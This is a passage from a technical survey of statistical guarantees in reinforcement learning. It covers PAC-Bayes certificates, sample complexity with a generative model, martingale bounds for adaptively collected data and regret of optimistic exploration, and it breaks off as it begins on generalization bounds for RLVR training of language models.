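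These precautions help with errors in measuring autocorrelation, but not with dependence that can't be seen in the recorded signals. In the divided warehouse, for example, rewards recorded in one half can look like those of a fast-mixing chain. Suppose each episode starts in a random half, and the robot earns about 1 per step in one half and about 0 in the other, so its return is about 100 or 0. With τ = 10, 100 episodes and a single fixed policy, the margin for δ = 0.05 is 4.1, but the measured return exceeds the expected return by more than that with probability 18 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality applied to whole episodes remains valid and gives a margin of 12.2.

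An autocorrelation time in steps is closer to the usual mixing time than to Paulin's τ, so it may have to be multiplied by 4 to 9 before it is used as τ. Han, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *MINT* that mixing times can be difficult to estimate from trajectories, and they designed their learning method to work without one.

### A prior that moves

The bound requires a prior that does not depend on the data, but PB-SAC repeatedly moves its prior towards the posterior because, in a network this large, even small changes to the weights add up to a large divergence. When both distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The action network has two hidden layers of 256 units each, with 65,536 weights between them. With σ = 0.01, if training moved each of these weights by 0.01, the divergence would be 32,768, and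 the margin in the earlier example would be about 406 on a return of at most 100. To keep the divergence at 5, the weights could move by only about 0.0001 on average.

Zitouni and colleagues reply that the bound still holds when the prior is moved. This is correct for a single certificate if the program moves the prior before it collects the new episodes, because the prior then depends only on older data and is fixed relative to the new episodes. The first move can take the prior 99 per cent of the way to the posterior, which explains much of the tightening. The certificate then measures the change since the prior last moved, not everything the robot has learned.

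Each certificate also has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and training produces about 50 of them, so the union bound gives no guarantee that they all hold at once. To guarantee this with 90 per cent confidence, each certificate would need δ = 0.002, which adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9 to the divergence in the formula.

### Weights on old episodes

The episodes come from the policy at the centre of the posterior, so the program needs importance weights to score the other policies. Zitouni and colleagues argue that clipping large weights is safe because, as Thomas and colleagues showed, it can only lower the estimated return. That argument requires returns that are never negative, but HalfCheetah subtracts a penalty for effort and can give negative rewards.

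Zitouni and colleagues' program divides the logarithms of the weights by their spread, exponentiates them and scales them to add up to 1, instead of clipping the weights. They reply that this has "the same conservative property" as clipping because every weight then lies between 0 and 1. But this is a form of self-normalization, which can increase some weights and so overestimate the return of a policy that does worse than the one that produced the episodes.

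To meet McDiarmid's condition, the proof also assumes that a change at step h alters the estimated return by at most γ^(h−1) R_max/n. Changing one action can have a larger effect, because it changes the weights on all later rewards. If every weighted reward lies between 0 and R_max, as Zitouni and colleagues assume, the effect can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the limit, a factor of 100 here. They reply that a change at one step alters all later steps, so the limits for those steps can be added together. However, the condition must also hold for two records that differ at only one step. The problem is less serious for a narrow posterior, whose policies act much alike and have weights close to 1.

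### Certifying the policy that the robot uses

The certificate applies to policies drawn at random from the posterior, but developers usually want to deploy the policy at its centre. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, a paper from June 2026, extends the certificate to that policy for linear systems whose cost is a quadratic function of the trajectory. The cost is convex in the system's response to disturbances, so the cost of the average response is at most the average cost, which the certificate bounds. The method also allows unbounded costs if the disturbances are normally distributed. The convexity argument fails for neural networks because the cost is generally not convex in the weights.

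When a simulator is available, the developer can certify the central policy more simply by stopping training and running the policy in new episodes. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 12.2 after 100 episodes and 6.5 after 358. This method requires no prior, importance weights or mixing time. At 500 steps each, 358 episodes take 179,000 simulator steps, whereas the episodes that PB-SAC collects for its certificates take up to 2.5 million. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when new data are scarce, as with the objects that Majumdar and colleagues used to train a grasping robot, because the same data can serve for both training and certification.

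## Planning from independent samples of every state and action

If a simulator can start from any state, a developer can also use it to estimate how the environment behaves and then compute a policy from the estimate. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced this setting in the late 1990s and called such a simulator a generative model. Trajectory trees use the same kind of simulator. Here the developer samples n independent next states for each of the SA state-action pairs. Mixing times don't matter because the samples don't form a trajectory.

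Let P̂(s′|s, a) be the fraction of the n samples for the pair (s, a) that led to state s′. These fractions define an estimated model, and a planning algorithm computes the best policy π̂ for that model. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1.

The running example has S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. Discounted returns then lie between 0 and 100, and the permitted error ε is 1.

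### The Hoeffding bound for the optimal values

Let Q\*(s, a) again be the optimal value of action a in state s, and let V\*(s) be its maximum over actions. Q̂\* and V̂\* are the same quantities in the estimated model. In the lecture slides *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson bounds the difference between Q\* and Q̂\* in two steps.

First, fix a pair (s, a) and average V\* over its n sampled next states. V\* is a property of the true environment, so it doesn't depend on the samples. The average therefore consists of n independent values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality applies. By a union bound over the SA pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ every such average is within

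t = (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2SA/δ)/(2n))

of its expectation.

The second step carries this error through the Bellman equation. Let e be the largest difference between Q\* and Q̂\* over all pairs. For one pair,

Q\* − Q̂\* = γ(E[V\*] − Ê[V\*]) + γÊ[V\* − V̂\*],

where E averages over the true next states and Ê over the sampled ones. The first term is at most γt. The second is at most γe, because V\* and V̂\* can't differ by more than Q\* and Q̂\* do. So e ≤ γt + γe, which gives e ≤ γt/(1 − γ), or

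e ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SA/δ)/(2n)).

Solving for n gives

n ≥ γ² ln(2SA/δ) / (2(1 − γ)⁴ε²).

The number of samples required grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The horizon appears twice in the error bound, once as the range of V\* and once because errors accumulate over future steps, and the sample count depends on the square of that product. In the example, this comes to about 5.2 × 10⁸ samples per state-action pair. Jamieson's slides give a bound twice as wide, which would require four times as many samples, but the version of Hoeffding's inequality on the same slides leads to the smaller number.

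### From the fourth power to the third

Hoeffding's inequality allows V\* to vary over its whole range at every step. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) showed that this can't happen throughout an episode.

The variance of a fixed policy's discounted return satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which the "reward" at each step is γ² times the variance of the next state's value, and later steps are discounted by γ² instead of γ. In the example the return lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. If the next state's value had a variance of 2,500 at every step, the variance of the return would be about 123,000. The typical variance at one step is therefore at most about 51.

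The variance at one step is typically of order 1/(1 − γ), so the standard deviation is of order 1/(1 − γ)^(1/2). Adding these errors over 1/(1 − γ) steps gives a total of order 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2) instead of 1/(1 − γ)². With Bernstein's inequality, the number of samples required therefore grows only with the third power of the effective horizon.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing after that. It breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. The next state's value is either 50.25 or 0, but its standard deviation is only 5 because it is almost always 50.25.

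With the constants that Azar and colleagues state, the requirement is

n ≥ 68 ln(12SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

for any error below 1. For an error just below 1, this is about 8.4 × 10⁸ samples per pair in the example, more than the plain Hoeffding bound. The third power produces a smaller number only when the effective horizon exceeds about 160 steps.

### A plan tested on its own samples

These bounds concern the estimated values, but a developer usually wants to know how well the policy π̂ will perform. The difference between its true and estimated values is the discounted sum, along its true trajectories, of the sampling errors γ(E[V̂\*] − Ê[V̂\*]). The earlier proof had V\* in place of V̂\*, and V̂\* is computed from the same samples as Ê.

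Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, because the planner tends to choose actions whose sampled outcomes happened to be good. The same problem arises when a policy is chosen by its recorded returns.

One way to avoid the problem is to use only the bound on Q\*. If every estimated value is within e of the true value, the policy that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). To keep this loss below ε, e must be smaller than ε by a factor of 2/(1 − γ), so the number of samples grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the fourth. The example then requires about 2.1 × 10¹³ samples per pair.

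Another way is to bound the sampling error for every possible value function at once. For a function with range 1/(1 − γ), this error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the estimated probability of any set of next states. There are 2^S such sets, so a union bound adds S ln 2 to the logarithm. The loss of π̂ is at most twice the resulting error in the values, which gives

n ≥ 2γ² (S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ)) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

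This is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ samples per pair in the example. The total over all pairs now grows like S²A, which is also the number of transition probabilities in the model. Jamieson points out that such a bound guarantees accurate values for every policy, although planning needs only one good policy.

In 2013 the three researchers who made the variance argument extended the bound with the third power of 1/(1 − γ) to policies, but only for very small errors. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their result required at least order S²A/(1 − γ)² samples in total. It was still unclear whether planning in the estimated model needed that many.

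### Making one state absorbing

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) removed most of this restriction by showing that V̂\* depends only weakly on the samples of any one state-action pair. The samples for actions in state s affect the estimated value of another state only through paths that lead to s.

The analysis therefore uses an altered model in which s is absorbing. An agent that reaches s stays there and earns (1 − γ)u at every step, so the value of s is u. For a fixed u, the values of all the other states depend only on samples from states other than s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to the samples of (s, a) and the values in the altered model.

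If u equals V̂\*(s), all the values in the altered model equal V̂\*, because the rest of the model receives the same value from s as before. But V̂\*(s) depends on the samples for s, so the developer can't fix this u in advance. Agarwal and colleagues instead cover the likely values of u with a grid. The plain Hoeffding bound shows that V̂\*(s) lies in an interval around V\*(s), and they place 1/(1 − γ)² evenly spaced points in that interval. Changing u by some amount changes every value in the altered model by at most that amount, so the grid point nearest V̂\*(s) gives values close to V̂\*.

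A union bound over the grid makes Bernstein's inequality hold at every point. With γ = 0.99 there are 10,000 points, which add ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 to the logarithm. For comparison, ln(SA/δ) is 9.9. The requirement per pair is of order

ln(SA/((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

for any error up to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. This is a guarantee for the policy, and it has neither the factor S nor the sixth power. When S is large enough, the total is smaller than S²A. The developer can then find a good policy from too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately.

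The result holds for any planning algorithm that solves the estimated model well enough. If π̂ falls short of the best policy in that model, the bound on the true loss rises by 9/(1 − γ) times the shortfall, or 900 times in the example. The planner therefore has to be precise, which takes more computing time but no more samples.

*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the guarantee to all errors up to 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. The guarantee applies once the total number of samples exceeds the order of SA/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Its algorithms modify the basic method by either adding small random perturbations to the rewards or planning conservatively.

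### Two endpoints instead of a grid

Checking a grid of thousands of values of u leaves an extra ln(1/(1 − γ)) in the bound. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) removes it by checking only two values.

If the estimated model has an optimal policy that does not take action a in state s, then deleting that action leaves V̂\* unchanged. V̂\* then equals a function that does not depend on the samples for (s, a), so Bernstein's inequality applies directly to that function.

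Otherwise, the optimal policy takes a in s. Let V_u be the values in the estimated model when s is absorbing with value u, and define two residuals:

φ(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − E[V_u],

φ̂(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − Ê[V_u].

A residual is zero when u is consistent with taking action a in s. The estimated value û = V̂\*(s) makes φ̂ zero. Hence

φ(û) = φ(û) − φ̂(û) = Ê[V̂\*] − E[V̂\*],

which is exactly the sampling error that the proof needs to bound.

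For example, if the robot that may break down does so in 0.9 per cent of the samples instead of the true 1 per cent, its estimated value is 52.9 instead of 50.25. The sampling error is 0.001 × 52.9 = 0.053, and substituting û = 52.9 into φ gives the same number.

Both residuals increase with u, because raising u by 1 raises u/γ by more than 1 and raises each value in V_u by at most 1. Zurek and Chen choose a margin B from Bernstein's inequality, without using the samples of (s, a). They take the points u₋ and u₊ at which φ equals −B and B. With high probability, the sampling error at each point is at most B, so φ̂(u₋) ≤ 0 ≤ φ̂(u₊). Since φ̂ is increasing and equals zero at û, û lies between u₋ and u₊. Since φ is also increasing, φ(û) lies between −B and B.

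The margin must account for how the variance of V_u changes with u. Zurek and Chen bound this change by the change in the residual, which gives a sharper result than bounding it by the change in u.

They conclude that

n ≥ 37² ln(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough for any error up to 1/(1 − γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated Q\* and every policy that is nearly optimal in the estimated model are then within ε of the optimum. The basic method achieves this without perturbed rewards or conservative planning.

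Removing ln(1/(1 − γ)) matters most for long-run average rewards. A developer can find a policy for that goal by planning with a discount factor γ close to 1, but the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must grow with the number of samples, n. A bound that contains the logarithm of the horizon then shrinks like √(ln n/n). With the new bound, Zurek and Chen obtain the faster rate 1/√n.

### A matching lower bound

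To show that the rate can't be improved, Zurek and Chen construct a family of problems like the robot that may break down. Every state except one earns 1 per step, and from each of these the agent either stays where it is or falls into the final state, which earns nothing. Most actions keep the agent where it is with probability γ. Each earning state also has a known, slightly safer action that does so with probability γ + ε′/2. In one earning state, a hidden action raises this probability to γ + ε′. A good policy has to use the hidden action in that state and the known safer action in the other earning states.

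A small change in the probability of surviving a step changes the expected return by order 1/(1 − γ)² times as much. Setting ε′ = (1 − γ)²ε therefore makes a wrong choice reduce the expected return by order ε. Each sample results in survival or breakdown, and breakdown has probability about 1 − γ, so one sample provides evidence about the hidden action, measured by KL divergence, of order ε′²/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ)³ε². The hidden action can be at any of (S − 1)(A − 1) pairs, and finding it with failure probability δ requires evidence of order ln(SA/δ). Dividing this by the evidence per sample gives the same rate as the upper bound.

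The proof covers non-adaptive sampling, in which the learner decides how many samples to draw for each pair before seeing any outcomes. The number may differ between pairs. If the learner can use earlier results to choose each query, the best lower bound that Zurek and Chen list contains ln(1/δ) instead of ln(SA/δ). Adaptive sampling might therefore reduce the logarithmic factor, but not the factor SA or the third power of the effective horizon.

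Azar and colleagues had already stated a lower bound with ln(SA/δ) in 2012, for estimating Q\* with adaptive sampling. Zurek and Chen found two gaps in the proof of the version published in 2013. First, the proof assumes that an estimate for one state-action pair needs only the samples from that pair. But in the problems it considers, the values of different pairs depend on a shared parameter. If 1,000 machines have the same unknown breakdown rate, testing one machine helps to estimate the rate for the others.

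The second gap is that the proof treats estimation errors at different pairs as independent once the number of samples from each is known. Under adaptive sampling, these numbers can depend on the outcomes. Suppose a learner has a fixed number of tests, tests the first machine until it breaks down, and uses the rest on the second. We can then infer what happened to the first machine from the number of tests on the second. These gaps leave the stated bound without a proof, but they do not show that it is false. Zurek and Chen avoid both problems by fixing the sample numbers in advance and proving their bound for the policy instead of Q\*.

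### The cost of more actions

Each new action in a state requires its own n samples, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to A. More actions also give more chances for a poor one to look good by luck, which adds the logarithm of A to the requirement for each pair. The total is therefore of order

SA ln(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Doubling the number of actions in the example from 10 to 20 raises the number of samples Zurek and Chen require per state-action pair by only 5.5 per cent, but it multiplies the total by 2.11. Their lower bound shows that both the linear factor and the logarithm are unavoidable for non-adaptive sampling.

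The learner has to try every action, unlike in behaviour cloning, but the number of samples it needs does not grow like A^H, whereas it can with importance sampling.

### A better rate with a larger requirement

The table gives how many samples per pair each bound requires in the example. The entry for Azar and colleagues is for an error just below 1.

| Bound | What it guarantees | Power of 1/(1 − γ) | Samples per pair |
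|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hoeffding | Q\* | 4 | 5.2 × 10⁸ |
| Azar and colleagues | Q\* | 3 | 8.4 × 10⁸ |
| Hoeffding, policy from the error in Q\* | Policy | 6 | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Hoeffding, all value functions at once | Q\* and policy | 4, with a factor of S | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Zurek and Chen | Q\* and policy | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

For estimating Q\*, Zurek and Chen's bound has the best possible rate but requires 33 times as many samples here as the plain Hoeffding bound. It saves one factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is only 100 here, but its constant is 37² = 1,369. It therefore requires fewer samples than the Hoeffding bound only when the effective horizon exceeds about 3,300 steps, or γ is above 0.9997. The bound of Azar and colleagues has the same power of 1/(1 − γ) but requires fewer samples than Hoeffding's beyond about 160 steps, because its constant is smaller.

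For the policy, the comparison depends on which older argument we use. Zurek and Chen's bound requires about 1,200 times fewer samples than the argument that starts from the error in Q\*. But with 100 states, the bound for all value functions at once needs slightly fewer samples than theirs, despite its factor of S. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, Zurek and Chen's bound needs fewer because of its better rate, 2.1 × 10¹⁰ samples per state-action pair compared with about 1.4 × 10¹¹.

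A bound's rate describes how the required number of samples grows. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies a third-power bound by about 8 and a fourth-power bound by about 16, whatever the constants. To find how many samples are enough for a particular problem, a developer has to evaluate every valid bound, including its constants, and use the smallest result.

Bounds that match up to constants can also be far apart. In the example, Zurek and Chen's lower bound shows only that finding a policy within 1 of the optimum requires an average of about 110 samples per state-action pair. Their upper bound is about 150 million times larger.

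For the robot that may break down, a small error in the estimated breakdown rate changes the estimated return by 2,500 times as much, and the standard deviation of one sample is about 0.1. If all 1,000 pairs behaved like this robot, the normal approximation and a union bound would give about a million samples per pair for an error of 1 in Q\*, though the normal approximation has no finite-sample guarantee. The plain Hoeffding bound requires about 500 times as many samples, and Zurek and Chen's bound about 17,000 times as many.

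## Data gathered by a learner that changes as it learns

With a generative model, the developer can choose in advance how many samples to draw for each state and action. A robot that learns by moving around changes its policy after every episode, so earlier outcomes affect which states it visits next and how often it tries each action. Its episodes are therefore dependent, and the number of samples for each state and action is random.

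### Stopping after a lucky outcome

Suppose a shortcut works half the time. A robot tries it once, stops if it worked, and otherwise tries it once more. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, giving a recorded success rate of 1. The robot fails and then succeeds with probability 1/4, giving a rate of 1/2, and fails twice with probability 1/4, giving a rate of 0. The expected recorded rate is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, although the true rate is 0.5.

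A robot that tries again only after a success has the opposite bias, with an expected rate of 0.375. Reinforcement learning often produces this pattern, because learners tend to repeat actions that went well and drop those that went badly.

The total number of successes does not have this bias. Under the first rule, successes minus half the attempts equals 0.5, 0 or −1, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its mean is zero. The bias appears only when we divide by the number of attempts, which depends on the outcomes.

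### Errors with mean zero given the past

A martingale difference is an error whose mean is zero given everything that happened before it. The outcome of each attempt minus 0.5 is an example, because the robot decides whether to make an attempt before it sees the outcome. If X₁, …, Xₙ are martingale differences and each Xᵢ lies in a range of width cᵢ given the past, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is

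P(ΣXᵢ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

This is the same bound as for independent variables. Hoeffding's proof uses independence to split the moment generating function of the sum into a product. Here we instead average over the last error first, with the past held fixed. Hoeffding's lemma shows that the mean of exp(sXₙ) is then at most exp(s²cₙ²/8), whatever the past was. We can replace the last error's factor with this bound and repeat the step until no errors are left.

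The inequality doesn't depend on a mixing time either, unlike the bounds for a fixed policy's long-run average, because it compares each outcome with its expectation given the past. In the divided warehouse, it limits how far the robot's losses can differ from their expected values in its own half, but gives no information about losses in the other half.

The inequality applies to the returns recorded during training. Let Xₖ be the return of episode k minus the expected return of the policy that produced it. The learner chooses this policy before the episode starts, so Xₖ has mean zero given the past. For returns between 0 and 1, 738 episodes are again enough to put the average measured return within 0.05 of the average expected return with 95 per cent confidence, even if the policy changes after every episode. The average expected return is taken over the policies used in all 738 episodes,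 and the last policy may be better or worse than that average.

### Random visit counts

A learner estimates the effect of an action by averaging over its visits to one state-action pair. Let V be a fixed function of the next state with a range of width H, and let the error Xᵢ be the value of V after the i-th visit minus its expectation. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) treat these errors as martingale differences and set Xᵢ to zero if the i-th visit never happens. For any fixed n, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds the sum of the first n errors.

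We can't simply replace n with the actual number of visits N. A learner that can continue for as long as it likes could wait until its average exceeds the margin for the current count, which will eventually happen with probability one. Jin and colleagues therefore use a union bound over all possible counts. If there are at most K visits, each count gets a failure probability of δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is then at most

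H √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

at every count, including the one that occurs. With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.87 times as wide as the margin for a count fixed in advance.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats the data as if the environment had drawn a list of K outcomes for each state-action pair before learning started, and each visit to the pair took the next outcome on its list. This doesn't change the distribution of the learner's data. For any fixed n, the first n outcomes on a list are independent. The learner controls only how many outcomes it takes from each list, and the union bound covers every number it could take.

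The same method works for steps selected from many episodes, as in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). The decision to keep a step may depend on the past but not on that step's outcome.

### Optimistic exploration

A learner that always takes the action with the best estimate may never return to a good action that failed the first time. Adding occasional random actions can fix this, but it can be extremely slow. Jin and colleagues give another combination lock example, in which the learner earns nothing until it has taken the right action H/2 times in a row. If all its estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first success. With four actions and H = 20, random guessing succeeds in about one episode in a million.

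Optimistic learners instead act on an upper limit for each value, so actions they have rarely tried look attractive. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, so values lie between 0 and H. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes

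Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Ê[V(s′)] + b(s, a),

capped at H. Here Ê is the average over recorded next states, V(s′) is the highest Q at the next step, and b is a bonus for uncertainty. The robot then takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

The bonus has to cover the sampling error in the average of V\*, the true optimal value at the next step. V\* does not depend on the data, so the bound for random visit counts applies. Let T = HK be the total number of steps in K episodes. A union bound over the states, actions, steps of the episode and possible visit counts gives

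b(s, a) = H √(L / (2N(s, a))), with L = ln(SAHT/δ).

If V is at least V\* at the next step, then Q(s, a) ≥ r + Ê[V\*] + b ≥ r + E[V\*] = Q\*(s, a). Every estimate is therefore at least the true optimal value, by induction from the last step to the first.

With 20 cells, four directions, H = 30, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bonus is 10.3 after 100 visits and 1.03 after 10,000. The original UCBVI bonus is larger, at 7HL/√N, where L is defined slightly differently. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduces the 7 to 2.

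### From bonuses to regret

Regret is the total expected reward that the learner loses over K episodes compared with the best policy:

Regret = Σ [V\*(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁)],

where πₖ is the policy in episode k and s₁ is the start state. Since the optimistic estimate is at least V\*, the loss in one episode is at most that estimate minus the true value of πₖ. This difference concerns the policy that the robot actually runs, so the robot's own data can correct it.

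The difference consists mainly of the bonuses along the episode, sampling errors of similar size, and martingale differences from the random next states. A policy can therefore lose a lot only if it visits state-action pairs with large bonuses or has bad luck, and each visit to a pair shrinks its bonus.

The bonus on the n-th visit to a pair is proportional to 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. With T visits spread over SA pairs, the sum of these terms is largest when every pair has T/(SA) visits, so the total is at most 2√(SAT). The bonuses then add up to at most H√(2L · SAT). The martingale differences add only a term of order H√T. Ignoring logarithms and terms that grow more slowly than √T, the regret is at most of order H√(SAT).

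### Hoeffding and Bernstein bonuses

The bonus above uses only the range of the next state's value. Azar and colleagues give a Bernstein bonus, which uses the variance of the estimated values in the recorded next states. By the same total-variance argument as in planning, the variances over an episode add up to order H² instead of H³, which removes a factor of √H from the regret bound.

Jin and colleagues obtain similar results for Q-learning, which stores one value for each state, action and step but no model of the environment. At the n-th visit, it moves the stored value a fraction (H + 1)/(H + n) of the way towards a new target. Older targets relied on less accurate values, so this fraction is chosen to give most of the weight to roughly the last 1/H of the visits. The effective sample size is about N/H, so the Hoeffding bonus is of order √(H³L/N).

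In the table, each rate is √(SAT) times the power of H shown, ignoring logarithms.

| Algorithm | Transition probabilities | Hoeffding bonus | Bernstein bonus | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | Same at every step | H | H^(1/2) | H^(1/2) |
| Q-learning | May vary with the step | H² | H^(3/2) | H |

These rates hold only for large T. UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus needs at least on the order of H³S³A steps, which is about 29 million episodes for the robot with 20 cells. Drago and colleagues also correct the condition for the Hoeffding version, which needs H times as many steps as the original theorem stated.

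The constants also matter. With the improved constants and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound for this robot falls below HK, the largest possible regret, only after about 3.4 billion episodes. The Bernstein bound does so only after about 150 billion, because it has a large term that does not grow with √T.

In simulations, however, Drago and colleagues found that both Bernstein versions had far lower regret than the Hoeffding version. They tested random environments with three states and three actions for up to a million episodes, so the guarantees rank the two bonuses in the wrong order for this number of episodes. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer swims against the current, reducing the constants in the Bernstein bonus cut the regret by almost half.

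### The sharpest rates so far

When transition probabilities may vary with the step, the lower bound on regret is of order √(H³SAK), which equals H√(SAT). Zhang and colleagues' algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for any number of episodes, except where the trivial bound HK is smaller. But the algorithm has large constants, and in Drago and colleagues' RiverSwim test its regret was still growing roughly linearly with the number of episodes.

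*Closing the Log Gap* (2026) removes the logarithms from the upper bound on expected regret when K is large enough. The resulting bound matches the lower bound in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) up to a constant.

Instead of using bonuses, a learner can start with a prior distribution over environments. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from the updated distribution and follows the best policy for it. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the regret of this method, averaged over the prior, is at most of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH², ignoring logarithms.

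If the transition probabilities are the same at every step and returns lie between 0 and 1, the main term can be √(SAK), which does not depend on the horizon. The bound in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) also has a term of order S⁸A³, which is 1.6 × 10¹² for the robot. Whether a better proof or algorithm can remove this term is still open.

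### Why √A in regret means A in episodes

Dividing the regret by K gives the average gap between the learner's policies and the best one. If the regret is at most c√(SAH³K), the average gap is at most c√(SAH³/K). To make it ε, the learner needs

K = c² SAH³ / ε²

episodes. Doubling the number of actions therefore raises the regret bound by only 41 per cent but doubles the number of episodes needed for a given average gap. For 20 cells, H = 30 and a gap of 3 (a tenth of the range), the formula gives 240,000 episodes with four actions and 480,000 with eight, leaving out c and logarithms.

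The developer can turn this average into a guarantee for one policy by using the policy from a randomly chosen episode. Jin and colleagues note that, with probability at least 2/3, this policy's gap is at most three times the average. According to Zhang and colleagues, even a learner with a generative model can't improve on this rate, so exploration need not increase the order of the sample size.

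### Values learned from the same history

The bonus only has to cover the error for V\*. But the regret proof also averages the learner's estimate V over the same outcomes used to compute V, as in planning from independent samples.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the robot has tried it ten times. Let V be 1 in the states that followed and 0 elsewhere. The recorded average of V is 1, but its true average is at most 0.1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not apply because V was chosen after the ten visits, so the errors at those visits do not have mean zero.

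Azar and colleagues split V into V\* and the difference V − V\*. The inequality applies to V\*, and the difference shrinks as the learner improves. The difference is large early in training, which is one reason their bound requires so many steps.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by updating the estimates for a pair only when its visit count reaches a power of 2, using only the outcomes since the last update. Once we fix a schedule of updates, the values at later steps depend only on outcomes from those steps, so they are independent of the outcomes at the current step. A union bound then covers all possible schedules. Because updates are rare, the logarithm of the number of schedules is of order SAH, apart from logarithmic factors. This is small enough because they bound the total error over all SAH combinations of state, action and step at once.

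When there are too many states for a table, the usual solution is a bound that holds for every value function the learner could produce. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* for a learner that must also meet safety constraints. They compare a version that collects a fresh batch of episodes for each policy with one that adds a single episode at a time and reuses all past data.

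The values in their main example depend on d_c known features. Each estimated value function depends on d_c coefficients and a d_c × d_c matrix that sets the bonus. The logarithm of the number of grid points needed to approximate every such function is of order d_c². This grid is enough for fresh batches, because the learner chose the policy before collecting the batch. With reused data, the policy also depends on the old outcomes, so the grid has to cover policies as well. If a policy has d_a parameters, the logarithm rises to order d_c² + d_a. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 30 features and 30 policy parameters give 930 instead of 900, which widens the confidence interval by less than 2 per cent.

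Tran and colleagues still use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for each new episode. The policy and the bonuses computed from earlier data are fixed before the episode starts, so the difference between their expected and recorded totals is a martingale difference.

Reusing data saves far more episodes than the wider interval adds. For a table of states and actions, the number of episodes needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε⁶ with reused data and 1/ε¹⁰ with fresh batches, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes with reuse and 1,024 times as many without it. The best known lower bound is of order 1/ε². Tran and colleagues point out that their optimization method already needs about 1/ε⁶ updates when the environment is known, so the remaining gap does not come from data reuse alone. For linear problems without constraints, *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear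 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also reuses past data with a uniform bound and needs on the order of 1/ε² samples.

Fitted Q-iteration has the same problem, because the targets in each round depend on a function learned from earlier data. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) mainly analyses fresh transitions, each used in only one regression. It also covers reusing one independent data set in every round, with a bound that holds for every pair of fitted function and target function. It does not cover general reuse of data from a replay buffer, as in deep Q-learning.

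## A language model trained on a finite set of prompts

Developers train language models in the same kind of cycle, in which the model acts, receives rewards and is updated before it acts again. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. As in behaviour cloning, the state is the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the action set is the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 4,096 tokens, there are about 10^20,480 possible answers, so a bound that contains A^H is useless.

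*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a lower limit on a trained model's accuracy. The formula for this limit includes neither the vocabulary size nor the answer length. The limit applies to the finished model, regardless of the training procedure. Its independent units are prompts, the questions or tasks given to the model.

### Finite prompts and finite answers

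Let h be an update, the change that training makes to a base model. Its expected reward R(h) is the average reward over new prompts and the model's random answers to them. Its empirical reward R̂(h) is the average over m training prompts with n answers each. We assume rewards lie between 0 and 1.

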